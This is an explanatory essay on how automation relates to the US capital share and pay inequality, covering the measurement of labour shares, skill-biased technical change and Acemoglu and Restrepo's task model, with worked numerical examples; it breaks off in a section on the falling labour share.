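# Automation, the capital share and pay inequality, and whether AI would repeat the pattern

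## Capital share, labour share and pay inequality

The labour share is the part of income from production that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of things such as machines, buildings, software, land and company shares. In the United States, the capital share rose after 1980, and pay became more unequal over the same decades. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute much of both changes to automation, meaning machines or software that take over tasks workers used to do. Their explanation is newly relevant because generative AI, software that produces text, code and images, could automate many more tasks. But the capital share and pay inequality are less closely linked than they seem, and most of the confusion about the link starts with the accounting.

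### What the shares measure

A bakery that sells bread for 100 dollars after spending 40 on flour and electricity has added 60 dollars of value. Statisticians sum value added across all firms to avoid counting the flour twice. The labour share is the percentage of value added that workers receive as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the rest. The main US series, explained in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, covers nonfarm business, about three quarters of the economy. In that series, the labour share stayed around 63 percent through the late 20th century and is now at its post-war low, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog.

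Splitting income between labour and capital takes several decisions, each of which changes the result. DiSalvo and York (2026), in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, broke down each dollar of US gross income in the second quarter of 2026. Employees received 50.4 cents in wages and benefits. After-tax corporate profits, interest and rent came to nearly 17 cents, and proprietors and business partners earned 6.7. About 17 cents covered depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software. Governments took the remaining 10 in production and corporate taxes. Counting everything except pay as capital income therefore gives a capital share of about half, although owners receive much less than that. DiSalvo and York write for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low taxes and so has reason to prefer the smaller figure, but their arithmetic is correct.

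Whether to subtract depreciation depends on the purpose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recommends the gross measure for comparing pay with productivity and the net measure for asking how workers share in what the country can consume. The choice affects the trend as well as the level. Bridgman (2014), in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?*, found that the US labour share had fallen much less once he removed depreciation and production taxes, and that the net share was still within its historical range. DiSalvo and York say much the same of 2026. They put employee pay at about 69 percent of net income in the late 1940s, 75 percent in the 1970s and 68.3 percent in 2026, and call this a round trip. That share has still fallen nearly seven points since the 1970s. The late-1940s figure also leaves out the work of farmers and shopkeepers, at a time when proprietors earned 18 percent of net income,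 compared with about 9 percent today. Over the same period, the part of net income going to profits, interest and rent grew from roughly 13 percent to 22.6 percent.

Self-employment income is the hardest to divide between labour and capital. A plumber who owns a van, for example, earns a single income from the work and the van together. *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) lists the usual conventions: count all of it as labour income, divide it in the same proportion as the rest of the economy, or assume that the self-employed earn the average employee's wage. On the 2026 figures above, counting all 6.7 cents as pay instead of none of it would raise the gross labour share from 50.4 to 57.1 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics multiplies proprietors' hours by the average hourly compensation of employees. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this method assigned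 proprietors more pay than their total income, so their capital appeared to earn a negative return. The Bureau cites work by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin that attributes about a third of the measured fall in the labour share to the assumption that proprietors earn the same hourly pay as employees.

A related problem is that owners of incorporated businesses can choose whether to take their income as salary or profit. Since the Tax Reform Act of 1986, many US firms have become pass-throughs, businesses whose profits are reported on the owners' personal tax returns. A dentist or consultant who owns one often pays less tax by taking profit instead of salary. In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022) estimate that this change in legal form accounts for one-third of the decline in the corporate labour share between 1978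 and 2017.

Paying employees in company shares further blurs the line between capital and labour income. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) quotes a paper called *Human Capitalists*, which added this equity pay to cash wages in US manufacturing. Including it shrinks the fall in labour's share since the 1980s by 32 percent. It also nearly eliminates the fall in the share going to highly skilled workers, which went from 17 to 11 percent when only wages are counted. Leaving out equity pay therefore makes the capital share look larger than it is and, because it understates skilled workers' pay, makes pay look more equal than it is.

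These three corrections of about a third each cannot be added up to show that nothing happened, because they apply to different series (nonfarm business, corporations, manufacturing) and they overlap.

Two components of the capital share have little to do with machines. One is housing. National accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would otherwise pay, 3.6 cents of the 2026 dollar, so in measures that cover the whole economy, more expensive housing can raise the capital share even if no firm automates. The other is pure profit, what a firm has left after paying its workers and the full cost of its capital. A firm with little competition can raise its profit by charging more. *The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (2023) puts pure profit at a fairly steady 18 percent of GDP, and so attributes most of the labour share's fall, from about 69 percent in 1970 to 62 percent in 2020, to capital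 excluding pure profit. This attribution is uncertain because both series vary a lot from year to year. Below, "capital share" includes profits unless stated otherwise.

### How unequal pay is

The labour share includes both a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wages, so it cannot measure inequality between workers. Jared Bernstein points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that it could rise simply because the highest earners did better while low earners fell behind.

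Labour income inequality, or pay inequality, needs separate measures, such as the college premium and the 90/10 ratio. The college premium is the percentage by which college graduates out-earn workers who stopped at high school. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings* (2026), full-time workers aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree had median earnings of 1,752 dollars a week in the third quarter of 2026, against 993 dollars for high school graduates, a raw premium of about 76 percent. The 90/10 ratio is pay at the 90th percentile divided by pay at the 10th. For all full-time employees, it was 2,919 dollars divided by 634 dollars, or about 4.6.

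The college premium does not capture pay differences among graduates, which are large. The 90/10 ratio among graduates is about 4.5, the same as for all workers aged 25 and over. The 90/10 ratio, in turn, does not measure pay differences above the ninth decile. Both figures come from a survey that excludes all self-employed people, including those with incorporated businesses, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), so a dentist who starts taking income as business profit instead of salary drops out of the data.

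The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole distribution, from zero, when everyone has the same income, to one, when a single household has all of it. Economists can compute it for pay or for total income, and the two are easy to mix up. For example, the figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) include business income, dividends and realised capital gains along with wages. They therefore track total income inequality and could rise in a year when pay gaps narrowed.

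### Ten workers

Suppose an economy produces 100. Five low-paid workers get 5 each and five high-paid workers get 8 each, so labour gets 65 and capital gets the other 35. High pay is 1.6 times low pay. Now capital's share rises by 5 points, which leaves 60 for labour.

The same shift towards capital can leave the pay ratio unchanged, raise it or lower it, depending on which workers lose. If all ten workers lose in proportion to their pay, the low-paid get about 4.62 each and the high-paid about 7.38, so the ratio stays at 1.6. If only the low-paid lose, their pay drops to 4 each while the high-paid keep their 8, and the ratio rises to 2.0. If only the high-paid lose, their pay drops to 7 each while the low-paid keep their 5, and the ratio falls to 1.4.

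Total income inequality also depends on who owns the capital. The table gives Gini coefficients for two extremes, one in which all ten workers own equal amounts and one in which the five high-paid workers own all of it.

| Who loses the 5 points | Pay ratio | Gini of pay | Gini of total income, capital owned equally | Gini of total income, high-paid own all capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting point) | 1.6 | 0.115 | 0.075 | 0.250 |
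| All, in proportion | 1.6 | 0.115 | 0.069 | 0.269 |
| Only the low-paid | 2.0 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Only the high-paid | 1.4 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.250 |

If everyone's pay falls by the same proportion, a higher capital share leaves pay inequality unchanged. It makes total incomes slightly more equal when ownership is equal, and less equal when ownership is concentrated. In the bottom right corner, the high-paid lose exactly as much in salary as they gain as owners, so pay inequality falls but total income inequality does not change.

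### Three different claims

The claim that a rising capital share "increases inequality" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

It may be a claim about ownership. Capital income goes mostly to people who are already rich, so when capital's share grows, total income inequality grows with it. Milanovic (2017), in *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, sets out when this holds. The Gini coefficient of total income splits into a labour part and a capital part:

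$$G = s_L R_L G_L + s_C R_C G_C$$

Each source of income affects the overall Gini coefficient through its share of total income (s), its own Gini coefficient (G) and a correlation ratio (R). The ratio equals one when ranking people by that source gives the same order as ranking them by total income. When a percentage point of income moves from labour to capital, the overall Gini changes by R times G for capital minus R times G for labour. A highly concentrated source of income therefore doesn't necessarily raise inequality when its share grows. Unemployment benefits have a Gini above 0.9, because most people receive none, but a rise in their share of income lowers inequality because the recipients are mostly poor.

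Capital income in the United States meets both conditions. Milanovic puts the Gini coefficient above 0.8 for capital income and at around 0.4 for labour income. If both correlation ratios were close to one, a shift of five percentage points of total income from labour to capital would raise the Gini of total income by roughly 0.02, even if relative pay did not change. In the U.S. Treasury's *Distribution of Income by Source* (2024), the top tenth of families by total income receive 38.2 percent of labour income and 78.3 percent of positive capital income. The top thousandth receive 3.9 percent of labour income and 31.7 percent of positive capital income.

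The size of the effect in practice is less settled. Milanovic cites a study of fifteen advanced economies in which a higher capital share was associated with a clearly higher income share for the top 1 percent. He also cites an analysis of household data from 43 countries that found a negligible effect on the Gini coefficient and attributed most of the rise in inequality to wages becoming more concentrated. These findings may be compatible, since capital income matters most at the very top, but the second is a reason not to treat the capital share as the main source of income inequality.

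Acemoglu and Restrepo make a different claim, that the same technology raises the capital share and takes tasks away from particular workers, whose pay then falls behind. In the framework of their 2022 paper, *A task-based approach to inequality*, automation always lowers the labour share of value added. It widens the gap between skilled and unskilled pay when it takes over unskilled workers' tasks, which they say has been its usual effect so far. The framework doesn't require automation to widen the gap. A machine that took over skilled workers' tasks would also lower the labour share, but its direct effect would be to narrow the gap.

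The third claim is about bargaining power. Platypus Economics' *No, the K-Shaped Economy Isn't Over*, a newsletter post by the economist Justin Wolfers from August 2026, describes an employer who can credibly threaten to move a factory abroad. The workers accept lower pay, and the labour share falls, even if the factory never moves and no machine replaces anyone. If the workers who lose bargaining power are in the middle or at the bottom of the pay scale, pay inequality rises as well. Automation and weaker bargaining power can therefore both explain why the capital share and the pay gap rise together. Distinguishing between them requires data on which workers' pay fell behind and what had happened to their tasks.

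The capital share and pay inequality do not have to rise together. Wolfers accepts that over the preceding year weekly earnings had risen fastest for low-wage workers, while labour as a whole was losing income share to owners. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, lists two ways AI could increase inequality: it could raise productivity mainly for people who already earn a lot, or it could automate work and move income to capital. The first could widen pay gaps even if the labour share did not change.

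Even if AI raises the capital share, pay inequality could rise or fall. The direction depends on which workers lost tasks to machines after 1980, and on whether AI would take tasks from the same kinds of workers or from the graduates and professionals who benefited last time.

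## From skill-biased technology to the task model of automation (1990s–2019)

Economists who studied US pay inequality in the 1990s had little reason to consider capital's share of income. In their data, the labour share was nearly flat between 1963 and 1992, while the pay gap between graduates and other workers narrowed in the 1970s and then widened quickly. They usually explained the widening gap by skill-biased technical change, the idea that new technology, especially computers, raised the productivity of educated workers more than that of others and so increased employers' demand for them.

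### Supply, demand and a time trend

The standard version of this argument comes from Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*. They reduced 320 groups of workers to two types, college and high school, and divided people who fitted neither according to how their wages had moved. Someone with a year or two of college, for example, counted as 0.69 of a high school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate. Relative pay then depends on how many workers of each type there are and how much employers want them:

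$$\log\frac{w_C}{w_H} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[D - \log\frac{x_C}{x_H}\right]$$

Here w is the wage of each type of worker, x is its quantity and D is the relative demand for college workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers swap one type for the other. When σ is high, a large increase in the number of graduates lowers their pay only slightly.

Nobody can observe D directly. Katz and Murphy let it grow along a straight line and fitted the equation to 25 years of data:

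$$\log\frac{w_C}{w_H} = -0.709\,\log\frac{x_C}{x_H} + 0.033\,t + \text{constant}$$

A 10 percent rise in the relative supply of college workers therefore lowers their relative pay by about 7 percent, which implies a σ of about 1.41. Growing demand on its own would raise their relative pay by 3.3 percent a year. Supply grew by about 4.5 percent a year over the whole period, which lowered relative pay by 3.2 percent a year, so the two forces almost cancelled out. Changes in supply growth caused the swings in the premium, which fell from 1971 to 1979, when supply grew unusually fast, and shot up in the 1980s, when supply grew slowly. Technology didn't have to speed up to produce the inequality of the 1980s, because steady growth in demand was enough once the supply of graduates grew more slowly.

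Katz and Murphy were "somewhat skeptical" of an elasticity estimated from 25 observations that are not independent. Their equation also fits worst from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, when the premium turned around. Other values of σ fit the same data if demand is not assumed to grow steadily. With σ at 4, demand growth would have slowed sharply in the 1970s and accelerated in the 1980s, implying a different history of technology.

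A more basic weakness is that the equation uses a time trend in place of a measure of technology. Shifts of employment between industries and occupations explained about a third of the growth in demand that the equation required. The rest happened within industries and occupations, and to explain it Katz and Murphy could do little more than cite early research on computers at work. The supply of graduates also doesn't explain why pay became more unequal among people with similar education and experience. This inequality rose steadily from the early 1970s, even in the years when the college premium was falling.

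### Cheap equipment and skilled workers

Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality*, replaced the time trend with a measurable variable, the stock of equipment. The price of equipment relative to other goods fell by about 4.3 percent a year between 1963 and 1992, and firms bought much more of it. If machines can replace unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones, which is called capital-skill complementarity, cheaper machines raise the demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones.

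Their production function has four ingredients: buildings (B), equipment (E), skilled labour (S) and unskilled labour (U).

$$Y = A\,B^{\alpha}\Big[m\,U^{a} + (1-m)\big(n\,E^{b} + (1-n)\,S^{b}\big)^{a/b}\Big]^{(1-\alpha)/a}$$

The inner bracket combines equipment and skilled labour into a bundle, and the outer bracket combines that bundle with unskilled labour. The exponents a and b control how easily one ingredient replaces another. The elasticity of substitution between unskilled labour and the bundle is 1/(1−a), estimated at 1.67, and the elasticity between skilled labour and equipment is 1/(1−b), estimated at 0.67. If the efficiency of each kind of labour stays constant, as Krusell and colleagues assumed apart from random shocks, the skill premium grows at roughly this rate:

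$$g_{\text{premium}} \approx (1-a)(g_U - g_S) + (a-b)\,\theta\,(g_E - g_S)$$

The first term is the supply effect that Katz and Murphy had found, in which the premium falls when skilled labour grows faster than unskilled labour. The second is the effect of equipment, where θ is a positive weight. This effect raises the premium whenever equipment grows faster than skilled labour, if a is larger than b. In a draft of the same title, Ohanian, Violante and colleagues (1997) reported that measured inputs alone, without an unexplained trend, could account for nearly all the variation in the skill premium over 30 years.

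The hypothesis has held up well as an account of the college premium. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality*, estimated the same model for 53 US industries between 1988 and 2018 and found capital-skill complementarity in 44 of them, but its strength varied greatly.

The capital-skill complementarity model has predicted the labour share less well than the skill premium. *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share* (Ohanian, Orak and Shen, 2021) extended the data to 2019, when the stock of equipment was more than eighty times its 1963 level. With parameters estimated on data up to 1992, the model tracks the skill premium well into the 2000s. But it also predicts that the labour share would rise from an average of about 69 percent to about 78 percent by 2019, while the actual gross share fell by around five percentage points.

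The model overpredicts the labour share because it treats skilled workers and equipment as complements. As equipment gets cheaper and more abundant, skilled workers in the model become relatively scarce and receive a growing share of income. Re-estimating the model on the full period reduces the error, because the fitted elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour rises from 0.66 to 0.76 on the revised data. Even then, the predicted labour share is two to four percentage points too high at the end of the period.

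Ohanian and colleagues suggest that equipment may have begun to replace skilled work, and mention artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. This is a guess about a parameter whose value changed because the model could not otherwise fit the labour share. The distinction between gross and net income gives them a better defence. Once they subtract depreciation, their labour share has no clear trend, and the model's average is 80.5 percent, compared with 80.7 in the data. How much this helps depends on the series used, since the Tax Foundation's net figures, described above, show employees' share falling by nearly seven points since the 1970s.

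### Falling pay at the bottom

Both models explain pay gaps better than they explain the level of pay. In the US, the real wages of men with little education fell over several decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that the usual kind of skill-biased technical change can widen the gap between skilled and unskilled workers but cannot lower unskilled workers' real wages.

The reason is that the two types of labour work together. Suppose computers double what each graduate can do. The economy now has, in effect, twice as many graduates and the same number of everyone else. High school labour has become relatively scarce, so an extra hour of it adds more to output than before, and its wage rises. Graduates gain more, so inequality grows, but neither group's pay falls. In the production function of Krusell and colleagues, at its estimated values, extra equipment also raises the absolute pay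 of unskilled workers even as it widens the gap. Changes in supply deepen the puzzle, because unskilled labour input fell by almost a quarter between 1963 and 2019, which should have pushed unskilled wages up further.

Weaker unions or a lower minimum wage could still have cut pay at the bottom, so the fall in real wages doesn't refute capital-skill complementarity. It does mean that some other factor must have outweighed the gains.

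The skill-biased account also requires very large productivity gains. If technology only makes graduates more productive, a 1 percent gain in their relative productivity raises their relative wage by (σ−1)/σ percent, because the things they produce become cheaper, which offsets part of the gain. At Katz and Murphy's σ of 1.41, that is 0.29 percent. To generate the trend of 3.3 percent a year, graduates' productivity relative to other workers would have had to grow by about 11 percent a year, doubling about every six years. If graduates earned a quarter of national income and nobody else's productivity fell, this would add nearly 3 percent a year to productivity in the whole economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo regard gains on that scale as unrealistic, and they seem right.

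### From workers to tasks

The alternative is to start with the work that has to be done and model whether people or machines do it. In *Workers, machines, and economic growth*, Zeira (1998) modelled an economy in which inventions let capital take over production that labour used to do. Producers adopt such an invention only where wages are high enough to make the machine worth buying. Rich countries therefore mechanise first and pull further ahead, which is how Zeira explained differences in productivity between countries. The model had only one kind of labour, so it could not explain pay gaps between workers.

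David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied the idea to inequality in 2003. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a review of this line of research, describes their model as the first to use tasks for a systematic analysis of inequality. The model divided work into three kinds: problem-solving and complex communication, which skilled workers did; manual work that is hard to reduce to rules, such as cleaning or driving, which unskilled workers did; and routine work, on paper or on a production line. Computers could do the routine work because programmers could write it down as step-by-step instructions. Computers also made problem-solvers more productive. They therefore competed with bookkeepers but helped managers, even though both might have an office and a salary.

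In 2011, Acemoglu and Autor set out a more general version, with low-, middle- and high-skilled workers and a continuous range of tasks from simple to complex. More skilled workers have an advantage in more complex tasks, and machines can take over tasks anywhere along the range. If machines take over tasks in the middle, they hurt clerks and machine operators, and middle-skilled workers' pay falls relative to that of both low- and high-skilled workers. The older model of skill-biased technical change cannot produce that pattern because it has only two skill groups.

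Machines have taken tasks from workers at different skill levels in different periods. Restrepo (2023) notes in *Automation*, a review of the field, that the spinning and weaving machines of the Industrial Revolution took tasks from skilled artisans, whereas recent robots and office software mostly took them from middle-skill workers.

### How the task model works

From 2018 onwards, Acemoglu and Restrepo turned these ideas into a workable set of equations. The simplest version, as Acemoglu and colleagues present it, starts with a good that requires many tasks, such as a phone, which needs design, assembly, testing, bookkeeping and marketing. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ, measures how easily a firm can make up for less of one task by doing more of another. When λ is below one, tasks are complements, so extra marketing does little to make up for too little assembly.

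Each task goes to whoever or whatever can do it most cheaply. If a clerk costs 30 dollars an hour and processes ten invoices in that time, an invoice costs 3 dollars. Software that processes one for 2 dollars gets the job, and software that needs 4 dollars stays on the shelf. Formally, the price of task x is the lowest available cost:

$$p(x) = \min\left\{\frac{w_g}{\psi_g(x)},\; \frac{1}{\psi_k(x)}\right\}$$

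Group $g$ earns the wage $w_g$ and has productivity $\psi_g(x)$ in task $x$. A machine that costs one unit of output has productivity $\psi_k(x)$, which is zero for the many tasks where no machine exists yet.

A group's wage then depends on how much work there is for it. Leaving aside general differences in efficiency, the wage is

$$w_g = \left(\frac{y\,\Gamma_g}{\ell_g}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where y is output, $\ell_g$ is the number of workers in the group and $\Gamma_g$ is its task share, the portion of all tasks it performs, weighted by their importance. More output raises the wage. More workers competing for the same tasks lower it, and so does a smaller set of tasks.

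Automation enters the model when capital becomes able to do a task more cheaply than the workers who have been doing it. Two numbers describe the shock for each group. One is task displacement, $d_g$, the proportion of its task share that the group loses. The other is the cost saving, $\pi_g$, on the tasks that machines take over. Wages change by

$$\Delta \ln w_g = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\Delta \ln y - d_g\right)$$

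The growth of output is the productivity effect, which every group shares. Displacement hits only the groups whose tasks machines take.

The same two numbers determine productivity and the capital share. If $s_g$ is a group's share of income, total factor productivity (the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital) and the capital share, $s_K$, change by

$$\Delta \ln TFP = \sum_g s_g\, d_g\, \pi_g$$

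$$\Delta s_K = \sum_g s_g\, d_g\left[1-(1-\lambda)\,\pi_g\right]$$

The second expression is always positive, because what firms now spend on machines in the automated tasks is new capital income, while labour income from those tasks has fallen to zero. Cheaper machines may reduce this spending, but not below zero.

In the older approach, technology only makes capital cheaper or more productive. The labour share then falls if capital and labour are easy to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution above one, and rises if the elasticity is below one. Many estimates are below one, so better machines should have raised the labour share. Restrepo uses the task model to explain why automation lowers the labour share of the firms that adopt it whatever the elasticity. Automation changes which tasks capital does, not just the price of capital in the tasks it already does. He is more cautious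 about the economy as a whole, because automation also raises wages elsewhere and moves business between firms and industries. These effects could offset part of the fall, though he thinks they are probably small.

### A case with numbers

In a simple example with λ = 1, each group's share of income equals its task share. Capital earns 35 percent of output, one group of workers earns 20 percent, and all other workers earn the remaining 45 percent. Machines take over 10 percent of that one group's tasks, which lowers the cost of those tasks by 30 log points, or about 26 percent.

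The capital share rises by 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, from 35 to 37 percent. Productivity rises by 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent. Output grows by the sum of these two changes divided by labour's initial share:

$$\Delta \ln y = \frac{0.006 + 0.02}{0.65} = 0.04$$

The displaced group gains 4 percent from output growth and loses 10 percent through displacement, so its wage falls by about 6 percent. Other workers' wages rise by about 4 percent, which opens a gap of ten points between the two groups. The income-weighted average wage rises by just under 1 percent. The same invention also raises the capital share.

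Output grows by 4 percent when productivity grows by only 0.6 percent because firms invest in more machines, and output includes those machines. Once the machines are paid for, the amount left for consumption rises by just under 1 percent. In this simplified version, machines wear out within the period, so the "capital share" is entirely the cost of replacing them. It corresponds to the gross capital share, which includes depreciation, and does not measure how much richer the owners of capital become.

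The size of the cost saving affects wages considerably but doesn't change the gap between them, because the same group loses the same 10 percent of its tasks in each row of the table.

| Cost saving (in logs) | Rise in capital share | Productivity | Output | Wage of displaced group | Other wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2 points | +0.1% | +3.2% | −6.8% | +3.2% |
| 30 percent | 2 points | +0.6% | +4.0% | −6.0% | +4.0% |
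| 225 percent | 2 points | +4.5% | +10.0% | 0% | +10.0% |

In the last row, the machine costs about a tenth as much as the workers it replaces. If the saving is any smaller, the displaced group ends up worse off than before.

The gap depends on λ. With λ at 0.5, the 30 percent saving lowers the displaced group's wage by about 13 percent and raises the others' wages by 7 percent. The gap doubles to 20 points, even though the capital share rises a little less, by 1.7 points. Workers crowded into fewer tasks produce more of them than firms can easily use, so the price of those tasks drops.

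As in the ten-worker example above, the effect on pay inequality depends on which group is displaced. Suppose λ is again 1 and the displaced group earns two-thirds as much per person as other workers. Automation then raises the ratio of higher to lower pay from 1.5 to about 1.66. If the displaced group instead earns 1.5 times as much as other workers, the ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.36. The capital share rises by two points in both cases.

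The calculation rests on some strong assumptions: displaced workers stay in their remaining tasks and do not compete for anyone else's, markets are competitive, and firms can get as many machines as they want at a constant cost. If displaced workers do compete for other groups' tasks, part of their loss spreads to those groups, which Acemoglu and colleagues call ripple effects. The last assumption is why average pay must rise. If the supply of capital is limited, part of the gain goes to its owners instead, and automation can lower average pay as well as the pay of displaced workers.

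### "So-so" automation

The first row of the table shows what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so automation, in which a machine is just good enough to replace a worker. Supermarket self-checkout is a familiar example. The firm saves a little and the cashier's tasks disappear, but prices hardly fall and the change creates little extra demand for labour elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, contrary to a common intuition, that "brilliant" technologies do less harm to labour than so-so ones, because a large cost saving makes the economy grow and raises demand for the tasks that people still do. This follows arithmetically from the model, but whether it describes the US after 1980 is an empirical question. It does fit the otherwise puzzling record of that period, when firms installed a great deal of new technology and pay gaps widened a lot, yet productivity growth was disappointing. Under skill-biased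 technical change, a large rise in inequality needs a large rise in productivity, as the figure of 11 percent a year shows, whereas so-so automation can raise inequality without one.

Offshoring has much the same effects as automation. If a company moves phone assembly to Vietnam, American assemblers lose the same tasks they would have lost to robots, and Acemoglu and colleagues use the same equations for both. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two using only data on pay and the capital share.

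### Better tools and new tasks

In the model, the effects of a technology depend on whether it takes over workers' tasks, and most technology does not. If software already manages a warehouse, improving it raises output and wages without displacing more workers. When λ is below one, the improvement also lowers the capital share slightly, because firms spend less on a task that has become cheaper.

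Augmentation, in which a technology makes workers more productive at tasks they keep, can lower those workers' wages. Acemoglu and colleagues use the example of a lighter and sturdier hammer. Carpenters get more done, but if builders need only so much carpentry, its price falls by more than the carpenters' output rises. Take λ = 0.5 again and a group that earns 20 percent of output. A tool that makes this group 10 percent more productive lowers its real wage by nearly 4 percent and raises everyone else's by about 6 percent. The capital share does not change. With λ above one, the group with the better tool would gain more than others. Whether workers are paid more therefore depends both on whether a technology augments them or automates their tasks and on how much more of their work people want to buy when its price falls.

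This result depends on the assumption that tasks cannot move between groups. If carpenters became cheap enough to take over other people's work, the gain would be larger. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that augmentation automatically benefits the people it makes more productive.

In this framework, new work is what reliably helps workers. New tasks enlarge a group's task share, the opposite of displacement, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement. The group gains from the extra tasks and from the growth in output, and the labour share rises. Radiology, for example, did not exist before X-ray machines, and management consulting, software design and app-based delivery also depended on technology that created work for people. Workers can spread their hours over more activities, so, unlike the carpenters, they do not drive down the price of the old ones.

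New tasks also explain why two centuries of mechanisation did not shrink the labour share to almost nothing. In their 2018 model, Acemoglu and Restrepo showed that an economy can automate continually and keep a stable labour share, so long as it creates new labour-intensive tasks at a matching pace. The stability that economists had taken as a constant would then be the result of two large, offsetting effects, automation and task creation, and could end if the pace of either changed.

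### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, tried to measure the two flows in the US. No statistical office counts tasks lost and gained, so they inferred them from industry data. They took the change in each industry's labour share and subtracted the part they could attribute to changes in wages and the cost of capital. The remainder was their estimate of the change in the industry's task content. They counted a fall over a five-year window as displacement and a rise as reinstatement, then added up the results across industries.

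Between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labour by about 0.48 percent a year, and reinstatement raised it by about 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to about 0.70 percent a year, with the largest acceleration in manufacturing, while reinstatement fell to about 0.35 percent. The result was a net loss of 0.35 percent a year, or about 10 percent over the three decades. Productivity also grew more slowly, so the general growth in demand for labour did less to make up for the lost tasks.

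These figures probably understate both flows. The method records only the difference between them, so an industry that automates its warehouses while creating jobs in design can show no change. Comparing the two periods is more informative than looking at the level of either flow. The slowdown in reinstatement deserves as much attention as the faster automation, because a third of the net loss would not have happened if new tasks had kept appearing at the earlier rate.

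To connect displacement to inequality, Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 paper compared their displacement estimates with changes in the demand for skills. The industries that lost tasks fastest also shifted most towards skilled workers. Before the 1980s, new tasks counteracted automation's shift towards skilled workers, presumably because many of the new jobs were open to people without degrees. Since then, new tasks have also favoured skilled workers, so the evidence suggests that less educated workers have lost out both from automation and from the new tasks that followed.

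Industry data cannot show which workers lost the tasks, so the link to individual pay was only estimated later, using 500 groups of US workers. The displacement figures are also obtained by subtraction, so they can count the effects of higher profit margins, offshoring and weaker unions as lost tasks, because each of these can lower an industry's labour share. Reassuringly, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the figures were strongly related to separate indicators of automation.

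## The falling labour share and its rival explanations (2012–2020)

In the years after 2012, economists proposed several causes for the fall in labour's share, including offshoring, higher profit margins and weaker unions. They first had to agree that the share was falling. Nicholas Kaldor had listed a constant labour share among the basic facts of economic growth in 1957, and most models assumed it, although Keynes had called its stability "something of a miracle".

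### Size and dates of the fall

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2012), in *Declining Labor Shares and the Global Rise of Corporate Savings*, reported that workers' share of corporate income worldwide had fallen by five percentage points since the mid-1970s. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2013), by the same economists, found that the share fell from about 64 percent in 1975 to about 59 percent in 2012. It covered only corporations, whose accounts record pay and profit separately, which avoided having to estimate how much of self-employed people's income was pay. Of the 59 countries with at least 15 years of data, 42 had a downward trend, and among the eight largest economies only the United Kingdom had no significant fall. More than 90 percent of the decline happened within industries, which rules out the shift from manufacturing to services as the main cause.

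For the United States, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, found no trend between 1948 and 1987. The decline began in the late 1980s, reversed briefly during the technology boom around 2000, and then sped up. Its size depends heavily on the treatment of the self-employed:

| US nonfarm business labour share, percent | 1948–87 | 2010–12 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
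| Published: self-employed earn employees' hourly pay | 64.6 | 58.3 | −6.4 |
| Self-employed people's capital earns a normal return, the rest is pay | 62.9 | 59.3 | −3.6 |
| Self-employment income splits like the rest of the economy | 62.7 | 58.1 | −4.7 |
| Employees' pay only | 57.1 | 53.3 | −3.9 |

Elsby and colleagues mainly used the measure in the last row, which needs no assumption about the self-employed. They also found that the earlier stability was partly luck. The move from manufacturing to services had been lowering labour's share for decades, while rising labour shares within industries, especially health care, had been raising it. From the late 1980s, labour shares fell within manufacturing and trade, and nothing offset the fall.

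Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) then brought capital's share to wide public attention. Piketty argued that a rising capital share increases inequality, which is the claim about ownership described above, not one about pay gaps among workers. By 2020, economists generally accepted that the labour share had fallen but disagreed about why.

### Cheaper machines

Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the global fall to the price of investment goods, which dropped by 25 percent relative to consumer goods after 1975, largely because of computing. If profits and other technology stay constant, their model links the labour share to the cost of using capital as follows:

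$$\frac{1-s_L'}{1-s_L} = \left(\frac{R}{R'}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

Here $s_L$ is the labour share, R is the cost of using capital, the primes mark later values and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ at about 1.25. At that value, a 25 percent fall in R lowers a labour share of 64 percent by 2.7 points. If σ were 0.75, the same fall would raise it by 2.5 points.

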